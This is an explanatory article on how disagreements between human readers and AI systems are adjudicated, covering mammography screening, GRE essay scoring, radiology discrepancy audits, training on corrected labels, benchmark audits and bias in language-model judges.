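Where there was no arbitration decision to use, Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's opinion. In these cases, the second reader had always agreed with the first, so the AI was always overruled and could not get a woman recalled if both humans had passed her. The AI had flagged 288 cancers that came to light between screenings or at the next round, but only 64 of them (22%) led to a recall in the simulation. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their detection figures as a lower bound. The same substitution makes the AI look better on false alarms, because it assumes that arbitrators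 would reject every false alarm that only the AI raised. The Swedish and German panels upheld some such alarms.

Elhakim and colleagues instead simulated an arbitrator with the same sensitivity and specificity as the real one. With the AI at its more sensitive threshold, the simulated programme detected 130 interval cancers, compared with 30 under the original double reading. The AI alone had flagged 139, so arbitration seems to have lost almost none of its early detections. But the real arbitrator's sensitivity was measured on cancers that at least one person had noticed, and tumours that only an AI has flagged are probably harder for people to see.

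One method therefore discards most of the AI's early detections, while the other keeps nearly all of them. When Warren and colleagues asked working readers to arbitrate such cases, they upheld about a quarter of the AI's flags on cancers diagnosed later. This is close to Sharma and colleagues' result, but the match may be partly chance because the AI systems and centres differed. Still, it suggests that a simulation using an arbitrator's average accuracy can greatly overstate how much earlier an AI would find cancer.

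Marinovich and colleagues assigned arbitrators' recall decisions at random in 1,000 simulations, varying the assumed accuracy to find how accurate arbitrators would have to be for the AI to help. Even if arbitrators recalled every woman with cancer, detection would rise only from 6.97 to 7.30 per 1,000 screenings. For the detection rate to reliably exceed the existing programme's, arbitrators would have to catch at least 63% of the interval cancers among the unarbitrated disagreements, or at least 91% if they also missed a fifth of the screen-detected cancers. If they recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women, the overall recall rate would exceed the programme's. The London arbitrators fell far short of 63%. Among healthy women whom only the AI had flagged, the Swedish panel recalled fewer than 6.5% and the German panel recalled far more.

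A simulation can also include deference to the AI. Suppose the third reader in the worked example adopts the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements and otherwise decides as before. The number of ill people found falls only from 90 to 88, but false alarms rise from 202 to about 350. If the AI were stricter than the human, deference would tend to add missed illnesses instead. The result depends on the assumed 30%, which cannot be estimated from old records because nobody in them was responding to an AI.

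The most cautious approach is to give a range. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) does this for 122,969 Norwegian examinations. With an AI that flagged as many women as a typical radiologist, the programme would have found 5.9 cancers per 1,000 if the consensus meeting caught none of the interval cancers sent to it, and 6.5 if it caught them all. The programme actually found 6.1. Because this falls within the range, the records cannot show whether replacing a radiologist with the AI would have found more or fewer cancers at screening.

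### When a human and a machine grade the same essay

Testing companies have combined human and machine judgements for years. These judgements are scores rather than yes-or-no answers, and small differences between two scores are normal, so the companies' rules need a threshold above which a difference counts as a disagreement.

ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used two such rules with its essay-scoring program, e-rater. Under the earlier *check-score* rule, e-rater's score never counted toward the final score. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the version in use in 2015 kept the human's score if it was within half a point of e-rater's. Otherwise, a second human scored the essay and the two human scores were averaged. Fewer than 5% of cases needed a third or fourth person. ETS explained in its research newsletter that the check could reveal a tired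 rater, or an essay with features that caused e-rater to score it wrongly.

In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued that the machine's score should count. According to the admissions firm Inspira Advantage (2026), the GRE now uses such a rule, averaging the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree and otherwise bringing in a second human and averaging the two human scores. ETS's guide for test takers, *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, confirms that e-rater scores the essays but gives no threshold for agreement.

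The two rules put different errors into the final scores. With the check-score rule, the machine's mistakes never enter the average, but they affect which human mistakes get re-examined. If the human and the machine both overrate a fluent but empty essay, the inflated score stands. With the newer rule, small machine errors enter at half weight, while a large disagreement removes the machine's score, even when the machine was right and the first human was wrong.

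More disagreement can make the final scores look better. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) biased e-rater to imitate training on weaker test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5 to 8%, yet agreement between the final writing scores improved. This is probably because the biased version sent more essays to a second human rater, and an average of two people's scores is steadier than one person's. Judging the software by the consistency of the final scores would therefore have favoured the biased version.

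Rules that act only when raters disagree can also miss anomalous ratings. *When raters disagree, then what* found this in a 1997 scoring session for a spoken English test, which brought in a third rating when the first two differed. The study recommended a statistical check for scores that don't fit the overall pattern of a person's results.

In *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, Hill (2001) tested how much adjudication improves consistency. More than 1,500 Pennsylvania students each wrote four essays, and two separate teams of three people scored every one. Hill could then apply the same rule to each team's scores and check whether the results matched. Calling in the third scorer after any disagreement between the first two meant rescoring 79% of the essays, but it only reduced the share that one team passed and the other failed from 14.0% to 13.3%.

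In a separate comparison of pass-fail rules, the choice of rule had a much larger effect on how many essays failed. When an essay needed a pass from both of a team's first two scorers, the teams failed about 42% of essays on average. They failed about 25% when one pass was enough, and about 33% when a third scorer decided the split cases. The two teams still reached opposite results on 13 to 18% of the essays.

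Judging each student on three essays instead of one improved consistency more than adjudication did. With three essays, the teams disagreed about only 8 or 9% of students, whether or not anyone adjudicated. Another scorer can correct a misreading of an essay, but it takes another essay to tell whether the student was having a bad day.

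## What do hospital audits of human–AI discrepancies find?

In screening and essay scoring, someone settles disagreements before the result goes out, but hospitals often look for them afterward. Once a radiologist has read a scan and signed the report, software compares the report with an AI's output for the same scan. If the two differ, a reviewer looks at the images again, and the hospital corrects the report if it was wrong. Such a *discrepancy audit* takes fairly little work because reviewers see only the mismatches.

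Comparing an AI's output with a radiologist's report can introduce errors. The output is already a yes or a no, but the report is prose, so software must first extract the radiologist's conclusion. If the software misreads the report, it may create a false disagreement, which wastes a little of the reviewer's time, or hide a real one, in which case nobody looks at the scan again. Assess-AI, a monitoring service from the American College of Radiology, uses a language model to extract answers from reports, according to the ICE Community, and each hospital investigates its own mismatches.

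Some audits check mismatches in both directions. Others review only scans where the AI found something the report doesn't mention. That makes sense for a hospital looking for missed diagnoses, but it leaves out the AI's misses and the radiologists' false alarms, so it can't show whether the AI or the radiologists read scans better.

### Lung clots at Northwell

Northwell Health, a network of 19 hospitals in New York, ran a two-way audit of scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Radiologists recorded "clot" or "no clot" in a fixed field of each report, a program checked those entries against the report's text, and staff resolved mismatches by hand. Aidoc's AI also classified the scans as positive or negative and coloured the suspicious spot on the image.

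Goldberg-Stein and colleagues compared radiologists with an AI that detects pulmonary embolism on 32,501 scans, in a study published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that the radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Chest specialists reviewed the rest and sided with the radiologist 88.7% of the time. They sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the AI had flagged a clot and 89.8% of the cases where only the radiologist had.

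The published percentages are enough to work out roughly how many scans fell into each group.

| AI | Radiologist | Scans | Counted as clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | Clot | 2,680 | 2,680 |
| Clot | No clot | 180 | 26 |
| No clot | Clot | 540 | 485 |
| No clot | No clot | 29,100 | 0 |

On these numbers, the radiologists found 3,165 of 3,191 clots, or 99.2%, which matches the sensitivity Goldberg-Stein reported. This calculation assumes that every agreement is correct, including all 29,100 scans in the bottom row. If both readers had missed a clot in one of every thousand of those scans, the radiologists' sensitivity would be 98.3%, and at one in a hundred it would be 90.9%. Mistakes in the top row matter much less. If one in twenty of the scans that both readers flagged had no clot, the sensitivity would still be about 99%.

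The specialists' decisions are also less settled than the precise percentages imply. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (2024) gives an earlier tally from Northwell, also for 32,501 scans and with almost the same agreement rate. In that tally, the radiologist was right in 545 of 708 disagreements and the AI in 163, or 23%. By 2026 the AI's share had halved to 11.3%. Most of the change came from clots that only the AI had flagged. The specialists upheld 37% of those flags in the earlier tally and 14% in the later one, which raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 97% to 99.2%. Neither news report explains the change. The choice of tally affects the AI's record far more than the sampling error in 700 disagreements would.

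Neither report mentions hiding from the specialists which reading was the AI's. The specialists also decided whether to amend the patient's report, which is hard to do without knowing what it said.

The radiologists could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports, so the two readings were not independent. Goldberg-Stein acknowledged that the study therefore couldn't fully measure the AI's influence on the radiologists, and described them as "AI-informed".

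### When radiologists have not seen the AI's answer

A Dutch hospital got nearly the opposite result with a clot detector from the same company. Radiologists at the University Medical Centre Utrecht had written their reports without any AI help in finding clots. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, then ran the detector on the scans of 3,316 patients. It disagreed with the report on 95 of them and was right about 69, or 73%. The AI had found 60 clots that the radiologists missed and had avoided nine of their false alarms. It missed 23 clots itself and raised two false alarms. (These errors add up to 94, one short of the published total.)

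Showing radiologists the AI's output could produce much of this difference, even if the AI and the radiologists were equally good at both hospitals. When a radiologist overlooks a clot but then accepts the AI's mark, the audit records an agreement instead of a disagreement in which the AI was right. The AI therefore scores worse in this kind of audit the more it helps the radiologists. If the Utrecht radiologists had seen the marks and accepted nine in ten of the correct ones, with everything else unchanged, 54 disagreements would have disappeared, and the AI was right in all of them. It would then have been right in only 15 of the remaining 40 (38%), despite having helped to find 54 clots.

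The two hospitals' results are hard to compare directly because about 22% of the Utrecht patients had a clot, compared with roughly 10% at Northwell, and the hospitals may have used different versions of the software. The Utrecht reference standard is also weakest for small clots, and 46 of the 60 clots that the radiologists missed were in the smallest arteries that the study considered. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues note that readers often disagree about small clots and tend to overdiagnose them, so other specialists might not have counted all 46.

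Another Northwell study tested AI from the same vendor. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes an audit of 3,856 scans for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists, who had no access to its results, had not reported. The published accuracy figures suggest that the AI was right in roughly 66 of 142 disagreements, or 46%, provided that it and the radiologists never raised the same false alarm. That is four times the AI's share in Northwell's lung-clot audit. Here too, the published sensitivities (84.6% for the AI and 71.8% for the radiologists) fit only if the AI and the radiologists never missed the same aneurysm.

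Disagreements can also become rarer over time. At Northwell, the odds of a disagreement about lung clots fell by about 8% per quarter, as Williams, Gandomi and colleagues report in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Diagnostic Discordance Between Radiologists and a Commercial AI Algorithm*. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found that radiologists in another American hospital system rejected 30% of the AI's clot flags in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers also used later scans to see how some of the disputes ended. The radiologists may have learned which flags to believe, or they may have stopped contesting them, and either would leave an auditor with fewer cases.

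Williams and colleagues also found higher odds of disagreement for patients over 65 and for Black patients, and interpreted this as uneven performance by the AI. That may be right, but the radiologists may instead have done worse on these patients.

### Audits that look only for missed findings

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) audited 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, looking only for findings that the software detected but the report lacked. The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, about a fifth. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor, Oxipit, reviewed all 5,289 and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists then reviewed those 47 and confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses. These were 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four patches of dense tissue.

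Many of the 5,289 flagged cases involved little real disagreement. Often the AI had marked something harmless or nonexistent, or the radiologist had described the finding in words too vague for the software to match. In a sample of 529 flagged reports, 18% used phrases such as "known extensive disease". The vendor's radiologist could dismiss most cases at a glance and spent about three seconds on each.

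Both sets of reviewers had a possible source of bias. Oxipit sells this review as a service, and each confirmed miss helps it make the case for buying, although forwarding hundreds of weak cases would soon annoy the customer. The two hospital radiologists were judging their own departments and were also authors of the study. They rejected 12 of the 47 cases, seven because the finding wasn't clearly there, three because it was already known and hadn't changed since earlier images, and two because it didn't matter clinically. The vendor's radiologist had no access to earlier images, so at least three of the rejections can be explained without assuming that the hospital radiologists were protecting their departments.

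The order of the reviews probably matters more than anyone's motives. The hospital radiologists could correct the vendor's 47 selections but never saw the other 5,242 cases. If the vendor's radiologist had wrongly dismissed only 1% of those, the audit would have missed about 52 relevant findings, more than the 35 it confirmed. Topff and colleagues call the number of misses very low, at 0.1% of all X-rays. This figure is better read as a minimum, because it also excludes findings that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

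*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a system that one hospital used on 111,674 urgent CT exams for bleeding inside the skull, neck fractures and lung clots. Health Imaging's *Natural language processing can limit report discrepancies between AI and radiologists* identifies the hospital as UMass Memorial Medical Center. The system alerted the quality team only if the radiologist's report was negative, the AI had flagged a problem with high confidence, and the radiologist had never opened the AI's result. Of the 46 alerts, 26 proved to be missed diagnoses.

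The system found 26 misses in 111,674 exams, but it could detect only one kind of miss. If a radiologist opened the AI's result and wrongly rejected it, no alert went out. The quality team also had no reason to look at the roughly 99,000 exams that the AI had not prioritised as positive. The hospital wanted to catch oversights quickly, and the narrow rule worked well for that. More than half of the alerts were real, and there were few enough for the team to handle easily.

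Reviewers may also be unsure, and yes-or-no results hide this. In a set of 2,349 lung-artery scans that Aidoc summarises on its website, the AI alone flagged 32. One radiologist upheld 17, rejected nine and called the other six "questionably positive". If the radiologist had had to answer yes or no for those six, the share of the AI's flags upheld could have been anywhere from 53% to 72%.

The next table compares how often reviewers upheld a finding that only the AI had reported.

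| Audit | Had the radiologists seen the AI's output? | AI-only findings | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langius-Wiffen and colleagues, lung clots | No | 62 | 60 (97%) |
| *Cross-Check QA*, urgent CT | No, though they could have | 46 | 26 (57%) |
| Northwell, aneurysms | No | about 101 | 55 (54%) |
| Northwell, lung clots | Yes | about 180 | about 26 (14%) |
| Topff and colleagues, chest X-rays | No | 5,289 | 35 (0.7%) |

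The chest X-ray software ranks last even though the radiologists hadn't seen its output. It disagreed with a fifth of all reports, on findings ranging from nodules to badly placed devices, and its findings counted only if they were clinically relevant. The Utrecht software addressed a single question and disagreed with 2% of reports. A strict threshold, a narrow task and unaided radiologists all raise the share of discrepancies that reviewers decide in the AI's favor, so the last column is a poor guide to which AI is best.

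### How well reviewers agree about a colleague's mistake

Some audits also require the reviewer to judge how serious a mistake was. For this, American radiology departments have often used RADPEER, a peer-review scale from the American College of Radiology. Its older version ran from 1 (the reviewer agrees with the report) to 4 (an error that a radiologist should almost never make).

*Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) tested the scale by giving 21 specialists the same 25 disputed cases. The researchers removed the original reports and the radiologists' names but described each discrepancy. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.11, and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers merged the four scores into two. Health Imaging quotes Bender and colleagues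 as concluding that the system "has little worth".

Kappa tends to be low when cases are all alike, and these were all disputed, so it may somewhat understate how much the specialists agreed. It also measures agreement on severity, and specialists who disagree about how bad a miss was may still agree that there is a clot. The finding is therefore more worrying for the chest X-ray audit, where reviewers had to decide what was clinically relevant, than for Northwell's yes-or-no question.

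Other reviewers have agreed much more closely. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, specialists re-read outside scans of bones and joints and agreed almost perfectly on how to score the discrepancies (kappa 0.93). Tissue examination later settled the diagnosis in 407 of the more serious discrepancies. Despite the specialists' close agreement on scoring, the second opinion was right in only 334 of these (82%).

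Reviewers who start from a finished report may be too ready to accept it. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), eight neuroradiologists produced two independent readings of each of 119 head scans. The two readings contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases and differed on the location or severity of a finding in 9.2%. Peer-review programmes report fewer discrepancies, possibly because reviewers defer to a colleague's report, or because they are reluctant to record a colleague's error. If peer reviewers do defer, auditors who see the signed report will tend to side with the radiologist too.

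*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think something was obvious once one knows how it turned out, can push reviewers the other way. A nodule is much easier to see under a coloured patch than on a plain image, so a reviewer may blame the original radiologist for missing something that few people would have caught. The patch may also persuade the reviewer that a harmless shadow is a nodule. The seven findings that the Dutch hospital radiologists couldn't clearly see may be examples, or they may just have been faint. Neither the Utrecht study nor the chest X-ray audit had anyone judge the same images without the AI's output, so the size of the effect in these audits is unknown.

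*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a study of First Read, an Aidoc program that drafts whole radiology reports. Independent specialists graded reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which ones radiologists had written with the program's help. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of the CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

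These specialists rated every report, so the results don't depend on whether the AI and the radiologist had disagreed. They used an adapted RADPEER scale, and individual scores are probably unreliable, but random scoring errors would normally shrink a difference between two groups of reports rather than create one. The result still depends on the two groups of cases being equally difficult and on the specialists not recognising the AI's writing style. It is also preliminary and was released by the product's vendor.

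### What the share of wins measures

When speakers at a European radiology congress in March 2026 discussed what a hospital should do if a radiologist rejects an AI's finding, the radiologist Hugh Harvey suggested looking at trends (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). He said that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is the problem, and if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist. This is a reasonable way to spot broken software, but it assumes that the majority is right, and in Utrecht the AI was right in almost three-quarters of its disputes with the department.

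Some people at the congress also worried that a hospital could use a recorded disagreement against a radiologist. Radiologists who share that worry have a reason to go along with the AI, and the audit would then miss those cases.

As in the FDA's example, if the reviewers are competent, the difference in wins equals the difference between the two readers' error counts. At Northwell, the radiologists won about 639 of the lung-clot disagreements and the AI about 81, so the signed reports contained roughly 558 fewer errors than the AI's output. That is good evidence against letting this AI report without a radiologist. But the radiologists had the AI's help, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would have done without it or how much it helped them.

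The Utrecht figures are better suited to that question. By the reviewers' count, the AI's flags could have added at most 60 clots to the radiologists' reports, if the radiologists had accepted every correct flag. But these figures don't show how many clots were missed in the 2,588 patients whom both the AI and the radiologists judged clot-free.

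## What happens when adjudicated labels train or grade a model?

A hospital that corrects a report after an audit changes one patient's record, but developers who train an AI on the same decisions change how it answers every similar case. An AI learns most from labels that contradict its own answers, and those labels can be wrong far more often than average.

### Corrections that teach the wrong answer

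In the earlier set of 10,000 invented cases, the human was wrong on 1,000 and the AI on 800. Suppose developers train the AI on the adjudicated labels.

| Adjudicator | Wrong labels among all 10,000 | Labels that contradict the AI | Wrong labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 (0.8%) | 720 | 0 |
| Even-handed | 326 (3.3%) | 750 | 138 (18%) |
| Favours the human | 484 (4.8%) | 1,052 | 368 (35%) |
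| Favours the AI | 414 (4.1%) | 478 | 46 (10%) |

With the adjudicator who favours the human, fewer than one label in 20 is wrong, but more than a third of the labels that contradict the AI mark a right answer as wrong. The adjudicator who favours the AI makes few wrong corrections, but corrects only 432 of the AI's 800 errors and confirms the other 368.

The usual training method adds to the imbalance. A label changes the model more if the model had given that answer a low probability. If the AI puts 90% on its own answer to a yes-or-no question, a contradicting label pushes about nine times as hard as a confirming one. With that confidence on every case, the wrong labels from the adjudicator who favours the human would supply about 19% of the total push, although they make up only 4.8% of the labels. For the even-handed adjudicator, the figures are 9% and 3.3%. (A real model is probably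 less confident on disputed cases, which would shrink the difference.)

Developers who train only on the disagreements, because those seem the most informative, get a much higher share of wrong labels. Of the 1,640 disputed cases, 15% are mislabelled under the even-handed adjudicator and 25% under the one who favours the human.

Training on these labels can still help. Even the adjudicator who favours the human makes 684 right corrections and 368 wrong ones. What the AI learns from the wrong ones depends on whether they follow a pattern.

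### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Suppose the adjudicator who favours the human rejects 40% of the AI's right answers in disagreements, whether the mass is faint or obvious. When an AI is trained on thousands of faint masses, most of their labels are still right, so this *random noise* largely averages out.

Now suppose the human nearly always labels faint masses harmless, and the adjudicator always sides with the human on them but makes no mistakes elsewhere. The number of wrong labels could be the same, but almost all faint masses in the training data are now labelled harmless, and more data only reinforces the error. This is *systematic noise*. The AI learns the human's mistakes that the adjudicator upheld.

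Ten verdicts from one model provide much less information than ten independent verdicts, because a model's answers to the same item are strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this correlation in every setting it examined, using repeated judgements of 250 items from seven language models. Such consistency is easily mistaken for accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, an AI judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of customer-service episodes but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

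Shared errors are also systematic from the AI's point of view, because every one of them carries a label confirming its mistake. Training can increase their number. Imagine that the next version learns all the labels from the adjudicator who favours the human perfectly, and shows the same pattern of errors on 10,000 new cases. It would be wrong on 484 cases instead of 800, which is a real improvement. But the human would make the same mistake on 448 of the 484, compared with 80 of 800 before training. A perfect adjudicator who checked only disagreements would find 36 AI errors and put its error rate at 0.4%, when it is really 4.8%. (People can drift toward the AI too, which has the same effect on shared errors.)

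### Experiments with corrected training labels

Adjudicated labels had an early success in grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, Krause and colleagues (2018) had retinal specialists discuss their disagreements until they agreed on a grade. A small set of these grades helped to tune a more accurate grading algorithm. The team also gave the algorithm sharper images, so the improvement can't be attributed to adjudication alone.

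Language-model researchers have since tried correcting training labels without a human adjudicator. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked four language models whether a text was consistent with its source and combined their answers. They removed or reversed the training labels that the combined answer contradicted with high confidence. Models trained on the cleaned data improved by up to 4%.

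The modest gain came from imperfect corrections. Where the combined answer was more than 95% confident, a little over two-thirds of the human labels it contradicted were wrong. Reversing all of those labels would therefore introduce a wrong label almost one time in three, close to the 35% in the invented example. Reversing them can still help, because the labels being replaced were wrong twice as often.

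*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) leaves even less to people. A panel of language models labels conversations using long written definitions, which reduced disagreement between the models by a factor of up to 57. People write the definitions and resolve the remaining disagreements, and the labels are meant for training classifiers, among other uses. In the study, models followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators did, which is a good reason to use them. But fewer disagreements also mean fewer cases for people to review. If every model misreads a definition in the same way, there is no disagreement to prompt a review, and a classifier trained on the labels learns the error.

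Wrong labels can also spread from one dataset to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many confirmed errors to dataset builders who copied labels without rechecking them, and warns that the same errors can end up in later benchmarks and training data. It suggests that if a model agrees unusually often with labels that stronger models reject, it may have been trained on those labels.

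### How researchers settle disputes between language models

The best-run adjudications hide from the adjudicator who gave which verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV (a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and its probability) and the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra each chose the better of two answers to 350 difficult questions. They disagreed on 69. A team member who had seen neither the judges' verdicts nor the official labels agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 57, agreed with JEV on one, and reached no decision on the other 11. This is one person's opinion, but 57 to 1 leaves little doubt that GPT-6 Astra is the better judge on these questions.

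The same person also rechecked items from a test of whether evidence supported the answers. Against the official labels for 240 answers, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32. After the recheck, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4, which reversed their ranking. Of the 26 items on which both had been marked wrong, 24 had official labels that the evidence did not support.

This review still concentrated on apparent failures. Of the 990 items across all three tests, it covered the 163 that at least one judge had got wrong according to the labels, plus 20 controls. Even if all 20 controls had been labeled correctly, as many as 14% of the remaining labels could plausibly be wrong.

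*Peerify* shows how much a label can depend on the evidence given to the models and the adjudicator. Two language models labelled 800 claims from peer reviews twice, once using the authors' reply to the reviewer and once using the paper itself. A person settled the disagreements, with the models' names hidden and their answers in random order. The final labels from the two rounds matched on only 175 claims (21.9%). About 20% would match by chance, given how often each label was used.

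The two rounds asked somewhat different questions, so both sets of labels could be right. For example, authors may concede a point that their paper never settles. But a model trained on one set would learn something quite different from a model trained on the other, even though both sets went through the same careful arbitration.

*Peerify* also had two people label 300 of the claims, including ones on which the models had agreed. The automated labels were wrong on 29 of them. If the arbitrator had made no mistakes, all 29 would be errors the models shared, about one in six of the labels they agreed on.

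Even medical experts sometimes disagree when they adjudicate the same passage. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) collected 834 passages from chatbot answers to medical questions. About 95% were passages on which people disagreed with each other or with an AI judge. Medical experts found factual errors in 84% of the passages and professional fact-checkers in 75%, and the two groups gave different answers on 27%. Two medical experts reviewing the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

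The first annotators had missed many of these errors, so a detector that caught them would have scored worse against the original labels. The AI judge also missed errors, flagging about three-quarters of the passages in which medical experts found one. Another 907 passages containing factual claims never went to an adjudicator, mostly because neither the annotators nor the AI judge had flagged them.

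Hiding the source of an answer cannot correct for a biased choice of cases. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built an index of which work tasks AI can speed up. During development, they asked three language models and four people to choose between the new index's label and an older benchmark's label, shown in random order with their sources hidden. But they had picked tasks on which their own label had a visible advantage. They acknowledge that any preference for their label was therefore favourable "by construction", and decline to use the results as evidence.

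They also describe a fairer test, which would sample disputed tasks at random and use annotators who know the occupations. It would also use the older benchmark's actual task labels. The original comparison used averages that often matched those labels poorly, so the adjudicators were partly judging answers that weren't in the benchmark.

### Benchmark audits that start with the model's failures

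Many benchmark audits recheck only the model answers that were marked wrong. Nahum and colleagues did this for 160 test examples from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers reviewed every example on which the combined language models contradicted the original label, without seeing either answer. The team kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it. The counts and accuracies below are calculated from the published percentages.

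| Dataset | Disputed labels | Decided for the models | Models' accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 (43%) | 61% → 78% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 (62%) | 66% → 87% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 (46%) | 83% → 91% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 (28%) | 78% → 84% |

Reviewers upheld the original labels in more than half of the disputes overall, but the models' accuracy rose on every dataset because this kind of audit can only raise a score. The blind review is still good evidence that the original labels contained many errors.

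When adjudication covers disagreements with several models, a model can also lose credit for some of its answers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* reviewed the 41 of 235 news summaries on which the dataset's label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. Adjudicators overturned the dataset's label in GPT's favor on 16 summaries, but GPT lost credit on six where they sided with Gemini, the only model that had disagreed with the label. GPT's accuracy rose from 86% to 90%, while Gemini's rose from 88% to 96%.

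Those adjudicators saw far more of the models' opinions than those in Nahum and colleagues' study, including each model's reasons and the exact words it flagged. If two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes settled the case, and the models under evaluation cast two of them. Where both models disagreed with the dataset's label, adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on this dataset and 87% on another. The models may have been right, but this design can't rule out that their reasons swayed the adjudicators.

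An audit of only the problems a model fails can miss flaws in the problems it solves. SWE-bench Verified asks an AI to fix 500 real software problems and grades each fix by running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, often because the tests rejected correct fixes. The audit left out the other 362 problems.

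At the time, the best model solved 80.9% of the benchmark. If all 82 flawed problems had been among its failures, deleting them would have raised its score to about 97%. But OpenAI also checked whether models had seen the answers in training, and every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Rechecking only the failures would have made the score look too low, even though some of the successes were not genuine. OpenAI stopped reporting the score instead of correcting it.

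The research group Epoch AI also warns that a fix can pass the tests and still introduce bugs they don't cover. It had estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems were invalid, but OpenAI's audit of the hard problems alone implies a figure of 16%.

The replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar trouble. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. That leaves 531 sound tasks by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, or about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. An audit of only the tasks it failed would have missed all of these. The 445 unflagged tasks got no deeper review.

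### When the adjudicator is also a model

An AI adjudicator costs less than a person, but it may favour answers like its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Better answers can't explain this gap, because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Revealing the names reduced the preference slightly.

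Such an adjudicator resembles the one in the invented example who favours the AI. About a quarter of that adjudicator's decisions in the AI's favour were wrong (288 of 1,162), and training on them would reinforce the AI's mistakes.

Much of the models' preference for their own output may come from writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story requirements, so there was no prose to recognise. Their preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know the source. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true, and labelling it as another's lowered the score. This suggests showing an AI adjudicator only the two answers in a human–AI disagreement, without explanations or sources, although it would then miss any useful reasons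 in the explanations.

Style can also put the human at a disadvantage. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while an AI judge strongly preferred the AI's stories. Neither had information about who wrote them. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, apparently because of their length and language. Some long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

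The size of the preference varies. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that three judges only slightly preferred feedback from their own model families, and used a majority vote to reduce the preference further. Choosing a judge from another company may not remove the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever made them.

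An adjudicator with no preference may still share the AI's mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break the link between the models' answers. Some of these "wrong" options were probably right, since the answer key has errors. On 134 questions, every readable model answer was the same and contradicted the key, so the researchers treat these questions as candidates for human review. A third model used as adjudicator would have confirmed the models' answer on many of them, without showing whether the key was wrong or the models shared an error.

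### When the adjudicator is less able than the AI

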